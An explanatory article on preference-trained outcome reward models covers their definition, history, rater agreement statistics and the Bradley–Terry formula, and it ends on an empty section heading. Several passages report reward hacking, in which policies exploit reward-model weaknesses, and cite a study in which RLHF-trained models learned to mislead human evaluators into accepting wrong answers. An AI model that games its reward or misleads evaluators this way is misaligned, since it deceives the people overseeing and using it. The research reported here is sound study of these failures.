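# Outcome Reward Models Trained on Human Preferences

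## What an outcome reward model is

An outcome reward model takes a request and a finished answer and returns one number, which should be higher when people would judge the answer better. AI developers use these models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers. They train the reward models on records of which of two answers to the same request a person preferred.

The scorer is itself a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). An ordinary language model uses these predictions to write a response to a user's text, which is called the prompt. To make a reward model, developers take such a network, add a small final layer that outputs a number instead of a next token, and train the whole model on preference labels. Each label records that a rater (a person who compares or grades responses) preferred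 one response to another for the same prompt.

A reward model is a function r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the complete response. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, define it as a map from prompt–response pairs to the real numbers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that higher values are meant to indicate closer agreement with human preferences. Whether they do depends on the labels and the training.

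Suppose the prompt is "My sourdough loaf came out dense. What went wrong?" A reward model might score three responses like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A. "The dough probably had too little time to rise. Next time, wait until it has grown by about half before you bake it." | 2.1 |
| B. "Dense bread can have many causes, including flour, water, temperature and time." | 0.4 |
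| C. "Sourdough is a traditional bread with a long history in many countries." | −1.7 |

Only the score margin, the score of one response minus the score of another for the same prompt, is meaningful. Adding ten to all three scores would leave every margin the same, so C's negative score does not mean that C is bad in an absolute sense. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the margin into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy shaped by comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measure.

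### Why developers want a scorer

A program can check a sum against an answer key or run code against tests, but no program can check whether the advice about the bread is any good. People can, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that they tend to find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score each one consistently. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems like this, where nobody can write down the goal but people recognise a good result when they see one.

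Reinforcement learning produces too many responses for people to rate. The language model under training (the policy) writes responses, receives a reward for each, and learns to write more like those that earned higher rewards. One such run in NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used 128 prompts and 2,048 responses per batch. A thousand such batches would hold about two million responses, and raters who read one a minute would need about 34,000 hours. They would also have to finish each batch before the next one could begin, since the policy changes in between. A reward model scores each response in a single pass through the network, which Besta and colleagues point out takes considerably less computation than writing the response.

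Developers use the scores in three ways. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training updates the policy to increase it. In data filtering, developers score many candidate responses and keep the best as examples for further training.

Best-of-N is a quick way to estimate how much the scores can improve responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) tested it with a small policy of three billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogues with preference labels. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, from a baseline of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Keeping the best of 64 raised it only to about 72 per cent. Because the judge was another language model, these results don't show how far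 people would have agreed.

### Where the method came from

People trained machines on human feedback before large language models existed. Lambert's history mentions TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions one after another, and takes as its main reference *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Christiano and colleagues. There, people compared short segments of play from Atari games. One network learned from their choices to predict a reward, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. This setup already had most of the modern arrangement, including the weakness that the agent learns from a model of human judgement rather than from the judgement itself.

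Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). According to Lambert, that paper established much of the vocabulary still in use. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues followed in 2022 with InstructGPT, a model for following all kinds of instructions, and their recipe became standard. They trained a language model on example responses, then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on about 31,000 prompts. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same training method as for InstructGPT but had collected the data slightly differently.

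### Two meanings of one name

The word "outcome" comes from research on mathematics, not from any of those four papers. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who introduced the GSM8K set of grade-school word problems, trained "verifiers" to predict whether a solution would turn out correct. By default, the verifier made a prediction after every token, which they hoped would push it to assess the reasoning along the way. Uesato and colleagues (2022) supplied the name, which distinguishes models that learn from final answers from models that learn from the quality of the reasoning so far. Lightman and colleagues kept the token-by-token prediction in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

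The training of these models differs from anything described so far. Write z = 1 for a solution that reaches the right answer and z = 0 for one that does not, and let p_t be the model's predicted probability of success at token t. Training then minimises the average over all tokens of

−[z log p_t + (1 − z) log(1 − p_t)].

Every token in a solution receives the same z, including the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. The method needs only an answer key, not pairs or preferences.

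Lambert keeps strictly to this older sense. For Lambert, a scorer trained to rank the correct solution above the incorrect one in each pair would still be an ordinary preference-type reward model, because the training compares two responses and scores each as a whole. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines an outcome-level model as one that predicts the probability of a correct answer. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does too, sorting reward models into preference-based and correctness-based ones and putting outcome models in the second group.

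Other researchers use the name for any model that scores whole responses. The outcome reward models of Xie and colleagues learned from preference pairs, and they count as "outcome" models because they score complete responses and do badly on fragments. Besta and colleagues make the same distinction. INF-ORM, a publicly available scorer trained on preferences, has the abbreviation in its name. So readers can't tell from the name ORM alone which labels a model was trained on. *GLM-5*, a 2026 report discussed below, lists "outcome reward models" among its training signals without specifying their labels.

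From here on, "outcome reward model", or "reward model" for short, means a model that gives one score to a finished response and that learned from human preferences between responses. A model that learned from right-or-wrong labels is called a correctness-trained outcome model. If a correctness-trained model returns 0.9, it predicts a 90% chance that the answer is right, and anyone with an answer key can test many such predictions. A reward model's score of, say, 2.1 is only predictive when compared with the score of another response.

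### A sum and a letter of condolence

Three other kinds of scorer can be used in place of an outcome reward model. A programmatic check applies a fixed rule. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead of the finished response. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment, then gives a verdict or score. These scorers can evaluate the same response very differently, as two examples show.

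Suppose a shirt costs £40 and the shop takes off 15 per cent. A response reads: "15 per cent of 40 is 8. 40 minus 8 is 34. The shirt costs £34." Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. A programmatic check compares 34 with the key and passes it. An outcome model trained on correctness has learned from the same kind of label, so its training also pushes it towards a pass. Zhong and colleagues list such false positives as the main drawback of scoring by final answer. A process reward model, which typically labels each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, should mark down both steps. A generative judge can redo the arithmetic in writing and may catch the errors. A preference-trained model's score depends on whether raters who saw similar solutions checked the arithmetic or only noticed a tidy layout and a right answer.

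The letter is to a colleague whose father has died. A program can check only whether it contains the father's name and stays under 200 words. A process reward model has little to evaluate, because a letter has no steps that are correct or incorrect. A generative judge might write that the second paragraph dwells on the writer's own grief, then give the letter six out of ten or prefer another draft. The preference-trained scorer returns a number, such as 1.3, without reasons. That number is based on what raters liked and disliked in thousands of earlier comparisons, and there may be no better evidence for a task like this.

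A learned scorer can pick better solutions to mathematics problems without checking their correctness in the way its users assume. Xu and colleagues had a process reward model choose among 16 solutions to each problem on four mathematics benchmarks, which raised the average score from the policy's own 64.4 per cent to 66.5. When they removed the question from the reward model's input, the average was still 66.1, so nearly all of the benefit in that experiment came from how coherent a solution looked by itself. Models that learn from preferences have even less in their training to tie their scores to the facts.

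### Preference-trained scorers in 2026 training recipes

In the InstructGPT recipe, reinforcement learning optimized only the reward model's score. Current recipes use several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three: human feedback; verifiable rewards, where a program checks mathematics or code; and rubrics, where a language model scores a response against a written list of criteria and combines the scores into one number.

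*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, combines rules, outcome reward models and generative judges in its general training stage, and gives reasons for using all three. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models provide steady signals efficiently but are more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy learns superficial patterns that raise the score without improving anything else. Generative judges are less prone to this but noisier. The paper gives no measurements to support these reasons.

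*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by dropping single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, while keeping rules and test cases for those that are easy to verify. On the hard-to-verify tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative judge using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek still uses a small, varied set of human annotations.

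Other developers now use human preferences to train the judge. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative judge for tasks without a checkable answer. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference response, and StepFun trained it on preference pairs with almost the same formula used for single-number scorers. NVIDIA trained the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and on votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Half a year later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reported that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that reason before they score had reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a judge on the Ultra model itself. In the most recent report in the series, *Nemotron 3.5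 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA still trains its "alignment teacher" (one of several specialist models merged into the final one) mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with newly collected preference data.

The evidence that generative judges are better scorers is more mixed than this drift suggests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which they generalised better than Bradley–Terry models, but Lambert reports that they tend to do worse on reward model benchmarks. Both could be true, because a benchmark tests a scorer on fixed pairs of responses, while in training a policy can search for responses that fool the scorer. The published recipes also come from developers who release their models' weights. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not disclosed their full training process, so how much OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rely on single-number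 scorers is not public.

Public evidence suggests that the preference-trained scorer, once the only reward, is now one of several, and that some developers have stopped using it. Human preference labels are still used, including to train judges. With these judges, as with the older scorer, the question is whether the response they select is the one people would prefer.

### From a higher score to a better response

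In the bread example, response A scored 2.1 and response B scored 0.4. Inferring from these scores that people would judge A better takes seven steps, and the conclusion is no more reliable than the weakest step.

1. Raters' choices are stable. Shown A and B again next week, the same rater would choose the same way, and so would most others with the same instructions. Where the choice is close to a coin toss, there is little for a score to capture.

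2. One number can represent the choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. Nor does one scale do justice to a beginner who wants a simple tip and a baker who wants the chemistry.

3. Training recovers that number. Developers have a limited set of labels, some of them mistaken, and the network has to find the scores that lie behind them.

4. The scores hold on unseen pairs. A model that has learned its training comparisons by heart is no use on a new question about bread.

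5. The remaining errors are not systematic. Scattered mistakes partly cancel over many responses. A steady bonus for length does not, and A is longer than B.

6. The raters stand for the people whose judgement is wanted. Contractors working through a guideline may want different things from a person with a dense loaf on the table.

7. The scores still hold when responses are selected for high scores. The best of 64 responses may have come out on top because it is good, or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a developer selects, the more the second possibility matters, and over-optimisation sets in when pushing the score up no longer improves the response or makes it worse.

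## What human preference labels record

A preference label usually reaches a reward model as only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The rater chose under particular instructions, in limited time and from a particular set of responses, and might have chosen differently on another day. Inferring that a higher-scoring response is better requires assuming, first, that such choices are stable.

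### One label from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected prompts for InstructGPT. Customers supplied about four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model, and hired raters wrote the rest. The custom
 prompts, which could have included the question about the dense loaf, came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI removed near-duplicate prompts, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training set.

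Language models then wrote between four and nine responses to the prompt. Most came from models trained on example responses, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The rater who read them was one of about 40 contractors OpenAI had picked using a screening test. The test checked, among other things, how often the contractors' rankings matched the researchers'.

The rater first scored each response separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then the rater ranked all the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. Raters were supposed to work out what the user had wanted and skip the prompt if that was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a rater could still misread the intention, since someone else had written the prompt.

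When a more helpful response was less truthful or less safe, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first in labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of its models. A rater following these instructions could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. If a rater ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, the ranking yields six preference labels:

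- A over B, A over C, A over D
- B over C, B over D
- C over D

Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training, so if a rater ranked two of four responses as equal, five pairs would remain instead of six. Training used only the pairs, not the scores from 1 to 7 or the yes-or-no answers.

Ranking saves time, but the six pairs are not independent judgments. If the rater misunderstood the question about the loaf, all six may be wrong. A ranking also hides any circular preferences, which can appear only when a rater judges pairs one at a time.

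### Other ways to ask

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues asked raters only to pick the best of four responses. This is quicker than ranking all four, but it doesn't record how raters would order the other three.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts. They asked for help with any task in a chat window and saw two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful one and the conversation continued from there, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Anthropic largely let the raters decide what "helpful" meant. The first round produced 44,000 of these comparisons. Later rounds added 52,000 with responses selected by best-of-N, usually from 16 candidates, and 22,000 with responses from models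 trained by reinforcement learning.

Another 44,000 comparisons came from "red-teaming", in which raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more* harmful response. These preferences have to be reversed before training. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, the data contained few examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains what is wrong with it. According to Bai and colleagues, models trained on these labels learned what to avoid but not what to do instead.

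Anthropic's raters could also indicate how strong their preference was. The company discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that records preference strength. Raters first scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then called one response slightly better, better or much better than the other and wrote down why. They could reject both as invalid, but NVIDIA did not let them call the two equal because it wanted them to look harder for differences. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

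NVIDIA gave raters much more detailed instructions than Anthropic did. It told them to judge first whether a response did what the prompt asked, then whether it was correct, then its formatting, then its clarity. It also told them to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal.

The same project collected both separate ratings and direct comparisons, which usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters consistently preferred one response, a difference that ratings alone would have missed. Comparisons don't record how good the responses are, so a choice between two excellent answers produces the same kind of label as a choice between two useless ones.

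The Arena website gives its visitors hardly any instructions. They type a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one of them or for a tie. Visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so nobody has to guess what the user meant, but the site doesn't ask them to check anything.

| Format | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Anthropic's chat data, Arena votes | Which response the rater prefers | How much better it is, and whether either is good |
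| Ranking of K | InstructGPT | The order of all K responses | How large the gaps are |
| Graded preference | HelpSteer2-Preference | Which response the rater prefers, and how strongly | Whether either is good |
| Separate ratings | HelpSteer2 | How good each response is on a fixed scale | Differences too small for the scale |

### How often raters agree

The simplest test of stability is to give the same pair to two people. If both chose at random, they would agree half the time. The early papers on language models reported agreement rates well above that. In one of them, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts.

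| Source | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Instructions of all kinds | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| | | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Open-ended chat | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

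Screening raters did not obviously help, since contractors who had skipped OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other slightly more often than those who had passed it. Bai and colleagues, who chose raters for their writing ability and did not filter them by agreement, call their own agreement figure poor.

Agreement rates have not risen much since. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (February 2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues reported on 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, who compared long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

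A rate like 71.4 per cent is compatible with two very different situations. Let q be the probability that a rater picks the more popular response in a pair. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If q is the same for every pair, agreement of 71.4 per cent implies a q of about 0.83, so each label is fairly reliable. But the same rate would arise if everyone recognized the winner in 43 per cent of pairs and chose at random in the other 57 per cent. Taking a majority vote over more labels would correct many errors in the first case but achieve nothing in the second.

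Stiennon and colleagues provide a way to distinguish these cases. On part of their data, they replaced single labels with the majority choice of three raters, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. If the noise had been spread evenly over all pairs, and the researchers had been as noisy as the raters, the formula predicts a rise to about 78 per cent. If every pair had either an obvious winner or labels chosen at random, agreement would not have risen. Most labels in that dataset therefore seem to have contained some real information, even where raters disagreed. The team still usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

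### Whether raters agree with themselves

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, but that doesn't explain why a rater would contradict their own earlier choice. In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their previous answers.

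The annotators chose the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 per cent) when they had first called that response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent) when they had first called it "slightly better".

With so few comparisons, sampling error alone could put the true overall rate between about 57 and 79 per cent. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. Since people could answer "about the same" on either occasion, some of the 24 mismatches may come from people who expressed a preference on only one occasion, rather than opposite preferences on the two.

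Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. A misread request or another person's taste can't explain why they changed their minds, so some of the disagreement between raters in other datasets probably also comes from individuals being inconsistent. The assumption that people make stable choices looks reasonable for clear preferences but weak for slight ones, where a single label may be little better than chance. This inconsistency also limits how often even a perfect reward model could match the labels.

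### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree because some are careless, because some responses are almost equally good, and because people want different things. Discarding labels helps with carelessness and averaging them helps with close calls, but neither resolves differences in what people want.

Carelessness is the easiest cause to detect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of missing responses, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) inserted responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked them down more than 97 per cent of the time. This is an easy test, but it suggests that most raters at least read the responses. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model did not improve. Carelessness is probably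 a minor cause in a well-run project.

People agree less often when the two responses are close in quality. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a weaker model, but about 65 per cent of the time when both came from the same trained policy. In such close comparisons, minor factors can decide the choice. NVIDIA's raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

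Developers often remove close calls. For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgments, then discarded the 10 per cent of pairs in which even those were far apart and the 22 per cent in which they averaged out to roughly no preference. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, because deleting disagreements raises the agreement in what is left. The higher figure reflects how clear the remaining 7,118 pairs are, not how well the raters judged. Removing doubtful labels can also waste information. Stiennon and colleagues found that it was better to include labels that raters had been less confident about than to omit them.

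Differences of taste are harder to isolate. On the same kind of scale, agreement among Lv and colleagues' experts was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but only 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. Taste could explain this gap because it would vary by subject, which carelessness would not obviously do. But the law reports may simply have differed more in quality.

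Raters can also agree about each quality of a response but disagree about which quality matters more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that raters agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from having to weigh helpfulness against safety. In such cases neither rater has made a mistake, and a majority vote only records which priority was more common among the people hired.

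### At a glance and after checking

A rater may consistently make a choice that they would take back after checking. Response A in the bread example advises waiting until the dough has grown by about half. Someone who has never baked can't tell whether that is right, and may prefer the response every time because it sounds sensible.

Anthropic told its raters to reward only responses that were both honest and helpful. Bai and colleagues still did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that raters often preferred responses with broken links, even though the raters could have checked a link with one click.

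Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to some of the prompts, including one to sound authoritative and persuasive and another to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 responses from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the responses sounded. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

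The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors overall, especially in assertive responses. But they reported more errors in cautious responses than in responses written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because good responses may also sound more assured. The misjudged error rates are harder to explain without bias, although the "expert" labels came from the researchers themselves.

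An earlier experiment in the same paper, on 900 responses, measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the prompt had much less effect. Raters' general impression of a response also affected how factual they thought it was. They judged responses that belonged to a different prompt to be less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts independently of the prompt. Raters in this experiment scored single responses instead of choosing between two, but a rater who overlooks an error when scoring a response will probably also overlook it when comparing responses.

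Training on human approval can make such errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning. For their question-answering experiment, they based the reward function on Arena votes. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether the models' answers were correct. The tasks came from QuALITY, a difficult question-answering dataset, and APPS, a set of programming problems, so the researchers knew which answers were right.

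Training made the models' answers more convincing but did not make the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on QuALITY and by 18.3 per cent on APPS, although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. These people had limited time and might have caught more errors with an hour, but many raters work under similar pressure. The result also means that a rater's error rate depends on which model wrote the responses. When a developer collects new labels on responses from a model already trained on human approval, as Anthropic did for 22,000 comparisons, its raters may be easier to fool than in the first round.

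### How much better labelling helps

One could object that these findings come from hurried raters with minimal instructions, and that developers can do better. Hosking and colleagues partly agree. They expect precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters to reduce the influence of first impressions, though some ambiguity would remain.

Two projects on Reddit summaries suggest how much good management can improve raters' agreement with researchers. Ziegler and colleagues gave their raters written instructions and about 100 examples, and agreed with them on the best of four summaries 46 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also gave regular feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They agreed with their raters on 77 per cent of pairs. Guessing would give 25 per cent agreement with four options and 50 per cent with two,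 so the first project closed 28 per cent of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, and the second closed 54 per cent.

Over the same period, the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, going from 47 per cent of that distance in the earlier project to 46 per cent in the later one. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the raters learned what the researchers wanted while the judgment remained just as difficult.

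Higher agreement does not guarantee fewer errors, because an assertive tone can mislead every rater in the same way. Tests of reward models trained on the labels give better evidence of label quality. Wang and colleagues cite results on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a public benchmark, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Models trained on Anthropic's data or on two other early datasets scored no higher than 60 per cent, while a model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the labels may not account for the whole difference in scores.

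The most direct test would have the same raters judge the same pairs before and after checking. Researchers on Stiennon's team came close to this when they discussed some of their comparisons. They then agreed about 95 per cent of the time, compared with their usual 73 per cent, which suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights rather than differences of taste. But colleagues also defer to one another, and these researchers already shared an idea of what a good summary was.

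Careful labelling takes time. Lv and colleagues had their experts read both reports in full before comparing them, write down the main reason for their choice and spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. They hid the names of the models, shuffled the order of the reports and warned the experts not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations. At that pace, three judgments on each of 5,651 pairs take 2,800 to 4,200 hours. Anthropic's 2022 data contained about 162,000 comparisons, and judging each one once at the same pace would have taken 27,000 to 40,000 hours.

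## From comparisons to a single score

Preference labels record choices between two responses, but a reward model has to score each response separately. Developers usually relate the choices to the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is also used to rank sports teams from match results. Using this formula requires assuming that one number per response can represent people's choices. That assumption is the second step in going from "this response scores higher" to "people would judge it better".

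### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every item i has a strength p_i greater than zero. The probability that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

If i has a strength of 3 and j a strength of 1, judges prefer i three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network can output any number. Lambert therefore writes each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

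P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

The probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the score margin. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, their strengths are about 3.32 and 1.49, so the first wins with probability 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69. The margin of 0.8 gives the same answer directly, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69.

For the three answers about the dense loaf, with scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −1.7, the formula gives these predictions:

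| Pair | Score margin | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.7 | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| B over C | 2.1 | 8.2 to 1 | 89% |
| A over C | 3.8 | 45 to 1 | 98% |

Margins add and odds multiply, so the first two rows determine the third. This is a strong claim about people's preferences, and it could easily be false.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model would be true. Each response has a fixed value, and each rater adds a personal leaning for or against it. The rater always picks the response with the higher total, and the choice looks random only because developers draw the rater at random. If the differences between leanings follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. If they follow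 a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. The choice of curve matters little, because the two models' predictions differ by less than one percentage point once their scales match.

On this account, a probability of 0.69 means that 69 per cent of raters prefer the response. The formula would be the same if every rater were inconsistent and chose it 69 per cent of the time. Raters disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices, so real labels probably reflect both kinds of variation.

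### What a score can and cannot mean

The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. If a developer added ten to the score of every answer about bread and subtracted three from the score of every answer about tax, the probabilities for all pairs that share a prompt would stay the same. Labels on such pairs therefore cannot be used to tell whether a bread answer that scores 2.1 is better than a tax answer that scores 1.5. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, which produces some relation between the two scores, but that relation is never checked against a label.

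This is harmless for best-of-N, since all the candidates answer the same prompt. It matters in data filtering if, for example, a developer keeps every response that scores above 1.0. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a February 2026 paper discussed below, lists the lack of a trustworthy cut-off among the main weaknesses of Bradley–Terry scores.

Adding a constant to the reward can also change which behavior is best when rewards accumulate over time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between paths of equal length could not reveal this change, because the difference in their total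 rewards stays the same. The problem doesn't arise when a policy gets one score for one finished response, but it might for a chatbot that received a separate score for each turn of a conversation, since a positive constant would reward it for keeping the user talking.

Multiplying the scores changes the predictions, unlike adding the same constant to all of them. Doubling a margin of 0.8 raises the predicted probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring response from 69 to 83 per cent. The labels therefore determine the scale, which depends on the raters as well as on the responses. If half the raters started answering at random, the 69 per cent would fall to about 60 and the fitted margin would halve to about 0.4, although neither response had changed.

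### One value for every response

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model and notes that they often fail in practice. One is that labels are independent, which is false when six pairs come from one rater's ranking. The others are that a single number determines preferences, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

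One objection to a single score is that a beginner and a professional baker want different answers about the loaf. Defenders of the model can reply that the score only has to represent raters as a group, though whether a group average is the right target is a separate question. A more practical problem is that a single score hides disagreement among raters. A response that half of them love and half dislike can get the same score as one that everyone finds acceptable.

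*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the number with a distribution. The network reads a response and gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the language model already assigns to those digits as its next token. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is then the sum, over every rating s, of

P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s).

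An answer full of chemistry might have an even chance of scoring 9 or 3, while a simple tip is certain to score 6. Both average 6, but their score distributions differ. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's score distribution has the same fixed shape and only its position varies.

Pairs alone still don't give these ratings an absolute meaning. Training on them pushes the ratings of chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, even if both are excellent. The paper adds labels of good, normal and bad, which steer ratings towards 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3 respectively. In a test on 100 good and 100 poor responses picked by experts, the model trained this way mostly gave ratings in the right ranges. But for general data, an AI system assigned the quality labels and people made only simple corrections, so the scale depends partly on another model's judgement.

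The gain in accuracy is modest. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry formula instead, it scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower across their benchmarks. On role-playing conversations, pairwise accuracy (the share of labelled pairs in which the chosen response scores higher) was 70.4 per cent for Bradley–Terry, 71.3 for the distributions and 72.1 with quality labels added. The absolute scale seems to be the larger benefit. To rank responses, the method averages each distribution into one number, which discards the information about disagreement.

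### When only the difference counts

Suppose 95 per cent of raters prefer an answer to a copy of it with one typo. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin between their scores must then be about 2.9. Suppose also that raters split evenly between the clean answer and a completely different one. The model then predicts that only 5 per cent of raters would prefer the copy with the typo to the different answer. But the typo would hardly matter in that comparison, and the actual split might be 48 to 52.

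The formula fails here because people find some differences easier to see than others. Raters easily spot a small flaw when two texts are otherwise nearly identical, but they have to weigh many things at once when the texts are very different. A margin of 2.9 can therefore reflect a large difference in quality or a small one that everybody notices.

The scores are still in the right order, because the copy with the typo is slightly worse than both of the others. A developer can therefore use them to pick the best response, but would be badly wrong to read the 5 per cent as a forecast or the margin as the amount of quality gained.

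### Preferences that run in a circle

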